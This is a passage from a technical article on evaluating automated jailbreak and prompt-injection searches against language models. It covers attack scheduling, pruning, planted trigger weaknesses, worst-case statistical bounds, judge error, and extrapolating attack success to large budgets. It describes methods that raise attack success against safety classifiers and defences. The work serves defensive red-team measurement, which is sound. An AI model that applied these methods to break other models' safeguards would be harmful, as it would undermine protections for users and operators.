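| Beam, GPT-4o | Competition mathematics | 37,980 → 22,760 | 68% → 67% |
| Beam, Qwen3 32B | General reasoning questions | 2,020 → 1,640 | 64.3% → 72.0% |
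| Monte Carlo, Qwen3 32B | Competition mathematics | 134,470 → 14,120 | 88% → 89% |

The 90% saving in the last row is the largest reported. Beam search with Qwen3 32B saved between 22% and 27% on mathematics. With Llama 3.1 8B, beam search's accuracy fell by between 0.6 and 2.2 points in five of six mathematics comparisons and did not change in the other.

All of these tests involve reasoning or planning, not attacks on a model. The final answers came from a majority vote among the surviving solutions, so losing one rare branch seldom mattered. A red team, however, may be looking for that rare branch. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis puts no limit on the chance of discarding a correct branch. They also point out that two steps can differ by a single digit or sign and still lead to different answers. Similarly, two candidate attacks with similar wording might get very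 different responses. The rescaling adds another risk. It always gives some node an uncertainty of 0, so the method cuts back on at least one family per round even if all of them are diverse.

### Choosing from a library of 30 attacks

Some evaluators start with a library of finished attacks and have to decide which to try. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) treats this as a choice among 30 fixed options, with at most five attempts per request, stopping at the first success. The simplest rule is to try the options in order of their success rates on 50 other requests.

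Another rule is *Thompson sampling*, which chooses at random but gives better odds to options that have done well. For each option, it keeps a Beta distribution, which represents how plausible each possible success rate is. With a past success rate of p, the distribution starts with the parameters

α = 5p + 1 and β = 5(1 − p) + 1

and has a mean of α/(α + β). The past record thus counts as five attempts. Before each request, the rule draws one value from every option's distribution and tries the options in order from the highest draw down. Afterwards, it adds 1 to α for an option that worked and 1 to β for each option that failed. This is called a Beta–Bernoulli update.

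For example, an option with a past success rate of 80% starts at α = 5 and β = 2, and one with 20% starts at α = 2 and β = 5. The weaker option gets the higher draw 4% of the time. If the stronger option then fails three times, its β rises to 5, and the weaker option gets the higher draw 17% of the time.

Under the remaining two rules, GPT-4o ranks the options for each request, using descriptions of the options and their past success rates. One of these rules also adjusts the ranking as results come in. The table shows how often each rule succeeded within five attempts against GPT-5.2, with no added defence and with three different defences.

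| Defence | Fixed order | Thompson sampling | GPT-4o ranking | GPT-4o ranking with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 77.6% | 79.0% | 79.8% |
| Reconstructing the intent of the request | 62.0% | 62.2% | 67.0% | 67.0% |
| Checking consistency under small changes | 51.0% | 54.8% | 54.0% | 55.0% |
| Safety classifier | 19.0% | 25.4% | 28.0% | 34.6% |

The old ranking is hard to improve on when the target has no defence. Against two other targets, Thompson sampling succeeded less often on the first attempt than the fixed order did (86% compared with 92%, and 50% compared with 59%), probably because its random draws sometimes put a weaker option first.

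The ranking became out of date when the defence changed. With the safety classifier, the option that had ranked first dropped out of the top ten, and the seventh became the best. The fixed order's success rate fell from 77% to 19%. Much of that fall probably reflects real protection, but the best rule reached 34.6% with the same 30 options and the same number of attempts. An evaluator using the fixed order would have missed working attacks on about 16 more requests per hundred than with the best rule, and so overrated the defence. Even the best rule tried at most five options per request, so it may have missed some working attacks too.

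Feedback can also make up for much of the missing history. With no past success rates and no defence, trying the options in random order succeeded on 19% of requests against GPT-5.2, whereas Thompson sampling reached 64%. Changing the order of the requests moved Thompson sampling's success rate by 2 to 8 percentage points. GPT-4o's rankings were more stable, but they took about 11,900 tokens per request, several times as many as the attacks themselves. However, roughly 90% of the input came from a cache.

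### Rare failures and a minimum share

Thompson sampling is designed to maximize the number of successes, which can be the wrong goal for a red team. Once an attack has worked on 50 requests, another success adds little, while the first success of a different attack reveals a new weakness. *Bayesian Best-Arm Identification for Selecting Influenza Mitigation Strategies* (2017) similarly notes that Thompson sampling is very good at keeping total losses low but is not the best way to identify the best arm.

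Suppose one option works on only 2% of requests, but no other option works on those. It takes 149 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. Thompson sampling will mostly stop choosing it long before that. If the option starts with no history and fails 20 times, its parameters are α = 1 and β = 21, and the chance of drawing a value above 0.5 is one in two million. If several other options work about half the time, it will rarely be among the first five.

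A few early failures can also cause a search to neglect a good strategy. *RedTWIZ* compared rules for choosing among attack strategies. A rule that took turns used one strategy 29 times, with 24 successes. A rule that picked the current leader 70% of the time and a random alternative otherwise used the same strategy only seven times, with four successes. A strategy that works 24 times in 29 would have four or fewer successes in seven attempts about 10% of the time. Thompson sampling used it 27 times, with 22 successes, so allowing for the uncertainty in a small sample may help to prevent this neglect.

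*Top-two Thompson sampling* makes the choice less one-sided. *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best Arm Identification* (2016) describes a rule that draws a leader as usual but uses it only with some probability, such as one half. Otherwise, the rule keeps drawing until a different option comes out on top, and uses that one. *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments* (2024) cites earlier work suggesting that an even split already performs well. However, the rule divides the other half of the attempts according to each option's chance of being the best, so it helps to separate the leading options but still rarely tries the 2% one.

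To keep testing such options, the evaluator has to give each one a minimum share of attempts regardless of its record. Suppose five of the 30 options are favourites, and each has an independent 30% chance of working on a request. Trying all five succeeds on 83% of requests. If one of the five attempts goes to an unpromising option instead, the success rate falls to 76%, or slightly above that if the unpromising options sometimes work. Over 100 requests, that gives each of the 25 unpromising options four attempts.

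Four attempts give a 94% chance of noticing that an option now works half the time, a 34% chance if it works 10% of the time, and an 8% chance if it works 2% of the time. A small minimum share for each option therefore takes little compute and can show that a ranking is out of date, but it will usually miss rare failures. Giving all 25 options 149 attempts each would take 3,725 attempts.

These figures assume that the search tries the unpromising option first. If it tries that option last, it reaches it on only 24 of the 100 requests. This uses about 76 fewer queries, but each unpromising option gets only about one attempt. Those attempts would all be on requests where the favourites had failed, and finding a new weakness there may be more valuable.

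A beam can set aside places in the same way. In the model with 40 candidates and a gap of 1σ, if the beam fills nine places by score and one at random from the other 31 candidates, the good node's chance of survival falls from 62% to 60%, but every candidate ranked below ninth has a 3% chance of staying in the search. With three random places, the good node survives 56% of the time and every candidate ranked below seventh has a 9% chance. Since the evaluator knows these probabilities, the randomly chosen nodes can also help estimate how many attacks the cuts miss.

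## What a finished search says about the worst case

A search can prove that a working attack exists, once a person has confirmed the response, but a search that finds nothing shows only that this attacker model, judge and pruning schedule did not find an attack on that occasion, however well it used its budget. The evaluator usually wants a *worst-case estimate*, which describes the most successful attack available against the target.

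*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a tree search over the target's possible responses to a single prompt. When the search finds an opening that is already harmful, it adds to a running total the probability that the target would write that opening. If it has found two such openings, with probabilities of 0.1% and 0.05%, the target's chance of a harmful response is at least 0.15%. More compute can raise this total but never lower it, and the responses that the search hasn't reached might add nothing or a great deal.

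The same holds when people do the searching. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that more than 400 participants in a public competition made over 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents and found at least one successful attack against each of the 13 target models. Most attempts failed, so a tester who made only a hundred could easily have found nothing against the most resistant models. Willison (2026) similarly points out that 6,000 failed prompt injection attempts don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail too.

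### The rule of three

Repeating the whole search does give a limit, though a narrow one. Suppose an evaluator runs R full searches on the same test request, each starting from the root with new random choices, and none succeeds. If p is the chance that one such search succeeds, all R fail with probability (1 − p)^R. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^R = 0.05, so R × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

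When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and the limit is about 3/R. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

| Searches without a success | Exact upper limit | 3/R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | no use |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

After ten failed searches, the next one could therefore still have up to a 26% chance of succeeding. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 300 failed searches, or up to 102,000 queries for a single request with TAP's settings.

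The limit applies only to searches of the same kind. If the attacker model never proposes a certain attack, p can be zero even if that attack works every time. The limit also requires repeated searches to differ. If every model runs at a temperature of zero, 300 runs might be nearly identical and count as little more than one.

If one search on each of 50 requests finds nothing, the 6% limit applies only to the average chance of success over those requests. For any particular request, R is 1 and the limit is 95%, so the worst request could be very easy to break and its one search could have failed by luck.

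### Why queries don't count as trials

A full TAP search sends 340 queries, and 3/340 is only 0.9%. Even if the queries were independent, 0.9% would be an upper limit on the chance of success per query. At that rate, another 340 queries would have about a 95% chance of at least one success, which is the limit the table gives for one search.

The queries are not independent either, because each candidate descends from earlier ones and pruning determines which families the search continues. Suppose one search in ten happens to start in a family where half of all later attempts work, while the other nine never reach it. If every search ran to the end, about 5% of all queries would succeed. But nine searches out of ten would return 340 failures, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that the rate was below 0.9%. That limit should be wrong at most 5% of the time, but it would be wrong 90% of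 the time. In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) likewise note that standard estimators become invalid when an attacker keeps revising the prompt.

Successful attacks can cluster heavily in practice. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which reports the company's safety tests of the model, includes attacks on the model while it operates a computer. An adaptive attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. When the model used extended thinking and had no added safeguards, about 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in one scenario. The success rate in that scenario was about 7.5%, 14 times the average.

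In another test, on web browsing, the attacker made ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios, and none succeeded with the strongest safeguards on. Applied to scenarios, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/129, or 2.3%, on the share of similar scenarios in which ten attempts would find an attack. Applying it to all 1,290 attempts would give a limit of 0.23%, but this would treat the ten attempts in each scenario as independent when they have a lot in common. Even the 2.3% limit treats a curated set of scenarios as a random sample.

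### Estimating how many attacks the cuts missed

Restarts measure how often the whole search succeeds, but they don't show whether pruning caused the failures. To measure how many attacks pruning missed, the evaluator can continue a random sample of the discarded nodes. Each discarded node has a known probability q of being continued, and each success counts as 1/q. For example, a node that would succeed if continued and has a q of 5% is sampled one time in 20 and counts as 20 when it is, so it adds 1 to the total on average.

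Suppose the searches discarded 1,000 nodes, about as many as five full TAP searches cut before their final rounds. The evaluator continues 50 of these nodes with up to 40 more queries each, and two lead to a working attack. The estimate is that 2/0.05 = 40 of the discarded nodes would have led to an attack within 40 more queries. With only two successes, the standard 95% interval is wide, from 0.5% to 13.7%, or about 5 to 137 of the 1,000 nodes.

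| Nodes continued | Successes | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 71 |
| 50 | 2 | 40 | 5 to 137 |
| 200 | 8 | 40 | 17 to 77 |

The audit of 50 nodes takes up to 2,000 queries, more than the 1,700 that the five searches used, but its result is consistent with anything from a handful of pruning misses to more than a hundred. It does show that pruning missed some attacks, provided people confirm the two successes it found. If one of them turned out to be a false positive, the estimated number of misses would halve.

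Unlike the rule of three for queries, this interval doesn't require the discarded nodes to be independent. It is valid even if the nodes belong to a few closely related families, because the evaluator chose the sample at random. The continuations still have to run separately, with none using another's results.

The 40 nodes should not be counted as 40 different weaknesses, because they might all lead to the same attack on one request, in which case pruning changed the result of only one search in five. They might also come from requests that the search broke by another route. To measure pruning's effect on the attack success rate, an evaluator should sample from the failed searches and count the requests with at least one discarded node that leads to an attack.

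The evaluator needn't continue every discarded node with the same probability. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 nodes scored just below the cut. The evaluator could continue 15% of those and 2.5% of the other 800, for the same total of 50. Each success near the cut would then count as 6.7 successes and each one further down as 40, so a single lucky continuation in the second group can double the estimate. Davidov and colleagues use similar weights to correct for limited sampling, and they prove that large weights weaken the guarantee. They cap the largest weight and choose sampling budgets that keep the average weight low. Every discarded node should have a nonzero probability of being continued, including candidates that the topic check deleted before the target saw them.

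### Planted weaknesses

Sampling discarded nodes cannot reveal attacks that the attacker model never came close to generating. To test for those, the evaluator needs a target with known weaknesses. The evaluator can train a copy of the target to comply under a condition that the attacker model isn't told about, confirm that the condition works, and then run the usual search. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) cites related work on password-locked models, which hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. No published study appears to have tested a pruned jailbreak search in this way.

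If a search finds 30 of 40 planted weaknesses, its detection rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of 59% to 87%. The stored search tree also shows whether the attacker model, the pruning schedule or the judge caused each of the ten misses.

A detection rate also gives an empty result a definite weight. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a new target has a weakness like the planted ones. After an empty search with a detection rate of 75%, the chance falls to

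(0.5 × 0.25) / (0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5) = 20%

A second empty search would reduce it to about 6% if the two searches missed weaknesses independently. They probably don't, because if this attacker model misses a weakness once, it is likely to miss it again.

It is hard to make planted weaknesses resemble natural ones. If the planted weakness is a password, a candidate that is almost right gets the same refusal as one that is completely wrong, so the judge's scores can't guide the search. Natural weaknesses may produce partial compliance first. Planting weaknesses that range from broad to very narrow would be more informative than planting a single type, but the detection rate would still apply only to weaknesses like those planted.

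### Stopping whenever the tester likes

Red teams seldom fix the number of searches in advance. They check the results as they arrive and stop when they have seen enough. As with the confidence rule for cutting nodes, each extra check adds another chance of error. For an average of many measurements, checking a 95% interval at ten equally spaced points gives a 19% chance that at least one of the ten intervals excludes the true value. A tester who stops when the results look convenient may end up with one of those intervals.

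Any-time limits also solve this problem. A *confidence sequence* gives one interval for each sample size, with a probability of at least 95% that all the intervals contain the true value. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains that, by a result from Howard and colleagues (2021), this guarantee is equivalent to being valid whenever the tester chooses to stop.

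The construction can be explained as a bet. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets at fair odds against the claim that the true success rate is p. If the claim is true, the gambler's chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%, however long the betting goes on. The confidence sequence excludes every p against which the gambler has reached 20 units. One simple strategy spreads the initial money evenly over all possible rates. After S successes in n trials, the gambler then has

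[S! × (n − S)! / (n + 1)!] / [p^S × (1 − p)^(n − S)]

For two successes in 50 trials, this reaches 20 at rates of about 0.09% and 20%. If the evaluator in the earlier example stopped at 50 continuations because two successes seemed enough, the interval would extend to about 202 nodes instead of 137. Its lower end would guarantee only the two already found. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) acknowledges that such intervals are wider. They let the evaluator add continuations later without starting again.

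A series of searches needs the wider intervals only once it has a success. Until then, checking the results early doesn't invalidate the rule of three. The rule's upper limit can fall below the true rate only if the series gets past a certain length without a success, and checking earlier doesn't make that more likely.

Confidence sequences can also account for the judge's errors. In *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026), a judge scores every result, and people audit some of them with known probabilities. The method builds one confidence sequence for the average judge score and another for the average difference between human and judge scores, then combines them. Suppose the judge reports success in 40 of 200 searches, and people check each search with a 10% probability. If they overturn two successes and no failures, each overturned success counts as ten, and the estimated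 success rate falls from 20% to 10%.

### Correcting a reported rate for the judge's errors

If the judge's error rates are known, a simple formula removes their effect on an average. Let θ be the true share of harmful responses. The judge's *sensitivity* is the share of harmful responses that it flags (the same as recall), and its *specificity* is the share of harmless responses that it passes. The judge flags true positives and false positives together, so

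reported rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction from epidemiology and gives a confidence interval that accounts for errors in both the calibration and the test. Suppose a judge flags 20% of 1,000 responses, and has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% on 100 harmful and 100 harmless human-labelled responses. The corrected rate is 0.15/0.85, or 17.6%, with an interval from about 11% to 22%. About 70% of the variance comes from the 200 labelled responses, so testing more responses without labelling more would narrow the interval only slightly.

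For a resistant target, the corrected rate depends almost entirely on the judge's specificity. If the judge flagged 3% of the responses, a specificity of 95% would make the corrected rate negative, which the method sets to zero. A specificity of 98% would make it about 1%. With only 100 labelled harmless responses, an evaluator can't reliably tell a specificity of 95% from one of 98%.

The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the correction becomes unstable when J is small and that J can depend on the model under test. On a set of biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. At 0.09, the correction turns an error of one percentage point in the reported rate into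 an error of about 11 points. Reusing one model's calibration for another can even reverse a comparison between them. A red team takes this risk when it calibrates its judge on an old target and then tests a new one.

The correction also stops working when the result is the best of many attempts. It estimates the share of responses that are harmful, but an attack success rate counts requests with at least one flagged response. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, for a J of 0.89. If it scores 340 harmless responses and its errors are independent, it has only a 3.3% chance of flagging none of them, which is its specificity for the whole search. If one of the 340 responses is harmful, the chance of at least one flag is 99.7%, so J for the whole search is only 0.03. The correction divides by J, which magnifies any error about 34 times. The judge's real errors are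 also correlated, so the 3.3% would be wrong.

Calibrating on random responses is not enough either, because the search selects the responses that the judge scores highest. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) recommend validating the whole selection and aggregation procedure. For a tree search, this means having people label a sample of complete searches, including some that failed. Labelling a failed search can mean reading up to 340 responses, so evaluators more often check only the successes. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a test of two Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests, used a second, independent judgement for every apparent success. This removes false positives but can't recover attacks that the first judge missed, so the resulting rate tends to be too low.

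### From small budgets to large ones

An attacker may have a much larger budget than the evaluator, so the evaluator has to extrapolate. The simplest method assumes that each attempt succeeds independently with the same probability p, so the probability that at least one of N attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The table compares this formula with published results on prompt injection. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the Opus 4.6 figures from VentureBeat, and the rest from the Opus 5 system card.

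| Target and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Formula | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, external benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, external benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, external benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 33% |

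The formula's estimate is too high every time because some cases are much easier to break than others. Extra attempts are wasted on easy cases and rarely help on hard ones. The formula is still a far better guide than the single-attempt rate to what a persistent attacker can do.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, allow for these differences. They assume that the success probabilities of the requests follow a beta distribution, fit it to n attempts on each request, and extrapolate with

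success within N ≈ 1 − (1 − success within n) × (n/N)^α

where a small α means that the remaining requests break slowly. Using 100 attempts to predict the success rate at 1,000, they report an average error of 1.66 percentage points in the abstract and 1.25 in the introduction, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. The rise for Opus 4.5 from 33.6% to 63% between 10 and 100 attempts implies an α of about 0.25. If the trend continued, 1,000 attempts would succeed 79% of the time.

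The small test can't establish whether the trend continues. As N grows, the formula always approaches 100%, because a beta distribution never gives a request a success probability of zero. A hundred attempts cannot distinguish a request that succeeds once in a million attempts from one that never succeeds. Feng and colleagues also assume that attempts on each request are independent, which excludes searches that learn from their failures.

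Jones and colleagues extrapolate over prompts instead of attempts. They measure each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the target responds with the prohibited behaviour, and forecast the highest probability in a much larger set of prompts. They first convert each probability p to a score of −ln(−ln p). Extreme-value theory suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to make the forecast.

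On this line, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the best of 100 prompts typically works 0.01% of the time and the best of 1,000 works 0.1% of the time. Then −ln p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 5.2 and then 3.9, so the best of 100,000 prompts should work about 2% of the time. If the second measurement had been 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the forecast would have been about 6%.

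They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among as many as 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. They also used the forecasts to choose between an attacker model that needs little compute and one that needs more, with the same total budget. The forecast picked the better model in 63% of cases, compared with 54% for always picking the one that was better more often. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time.

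The main objection to such forecasts is that the highest scores in a small sample may not come from the part of the distribution that determines the worst case. Suppose one prompt in 5,000 belongs to a different family that works half the time. A sample of 1,000 prompts has an 82% chance of containing none of them. If it contains none, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary prompts, and the evaluator might forecast a highest success rate of 2% for a set of 100,000 prompts that almost certainly includes some that work 50% of the time. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that ten points make the fit sensitive to chance, that their sample may not reach the extreme tail, and that they haven't tested attackers who adapt. Their longest forecasts cover three orders of magnitude.

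Davidov and colleagues make a weaker claim with fewer assumptions. They treat the number of attempts before a prompt first produces an unsafe response the way medical researchers treat survival times. A prompt that has produced no unsafe response when its budget runs out is *censored*, like a patient who is alive when a trial ends. Their method predicts how many attempts a given share of new prompts, such as 90%, should survive. Attempts on the same prompt may depend on each other in any way, so the method can be applied to an adaptive search.

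The evaluator has to set each prompt's budget before sampling begins and can't extend it for prompts that look promising. The new prompts also have to come from the same distribution as the old ones. A guarantee for 90% of prompts still allows the other 10% to fail sooner, and the worst case may be among them.

### How developers and official testers report attempts

The meaning of an attack success rate depends on what evaluators count. *The Great Pretender* (2026) contrasts two scoring methods for repeated attempts on the same request. One counts a success if any attempt works, and the other only if all of them do. An attack that works 30% of the time has a 97% success rate over ten attempts under the first method and almost 0% under the second. The first method is more relevant when an attacker needs only one success. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports the share of all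 responses that break the rules, both with and without an attack. This makes models easier to compare but describes the average attack rather than the worst case.

In January 2025 guidance published on NIST's website, CAISI advised that testing attacks over multiple attempts may give more realistic results. In a comparison of safety documents from spring 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 gave prompt-injection results at several numbers of attempts, while OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score. Google and Meta published no multi-attempt results for their models.

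The Opus 5 card reports both the share of attempts that succeed and the number of scenarios with at least one success. In the coding test, attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in eight of 40 scenarios without added safeguards and in 11 with them. The safeguards probably didn't make any scenario easier to attack. If they didn't, 200 attempts without safeguards missed at least three vulnerable scenarios.

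The number of attempts matters even without an attack. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B unaltered. With one response per request, none counted as a success. With 100 responses per request, half of the requests had at least one response that a Qwen3 judge rated as harmful. A simple check for refusal phrases gave 100%, and some of the responses were incoherent or unrelated, so the 50% may include false positives too. Changing the number of attempts and the structure of the search also moved one attack method from 32 percentage points ahead of another to 50 points behind it.

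*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) compared the success rate of an attack's best single configuration with the share of requests on which at least one configuration succeeded. Across two types of attack and three targets, the combined share was 18 to 33 percentage points higher. A report that gives only the best configuration's result can therefore leave out weaknesses that the evaluators found. If every configuration had its own budget, part of the difference comes from making more attempts, so the report should also state the combined budget.

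### What a report should state

Readers of a red-teaming report need enough detail to work out what the search could have missed. The table uses invented results for a test of 50 requests, in which the search found jailbreaks for 12 and failed on the other 38.

| Item | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Width, branching factor and depth | 10, 4 and 10, with an average of 210 queries per empty search | Many searches end well short of their maximum |
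| Scorings per node | One response, scored four times | Determines how often noise removes a good node |
| Judge error | Sensitivity 90% (82% to 95%), measured on 100 harmful responses from this target | A judge tested on another target may do worse on this one |
| Restarts | Ten searches on each of the 38 unbroken requests | Limits the chance that another search would succeed to 26% for each request |
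| Stopping rule | First success confirmed by a person, otherwise after ten searches | Shows whether false positives or early looks could have affected the result |
| Estimated miss rate | 40 of 1,000 discarded nodes (5 to 137) led to an attack within 40 more queries, and the search found 30 of 40 planted weaknesses | Separates pruning misses from attacks the search never approached |

The two estimates in the last row should stay separate because adding them would count some misses twice. The first measures what pruning discarded, and the second measures how often the whole search, pruning included, misses known weaknesses.

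The evaluator should also keep the full tree, including the discarded nodes and their responses and scores. Ten searches on each of 50 requests produce at most 170,000 short records. These may contain working attacks, so they are unsuitable for publication. However, another team with access could rescore them with a better judge or continue from different nodes without repeating the original search.
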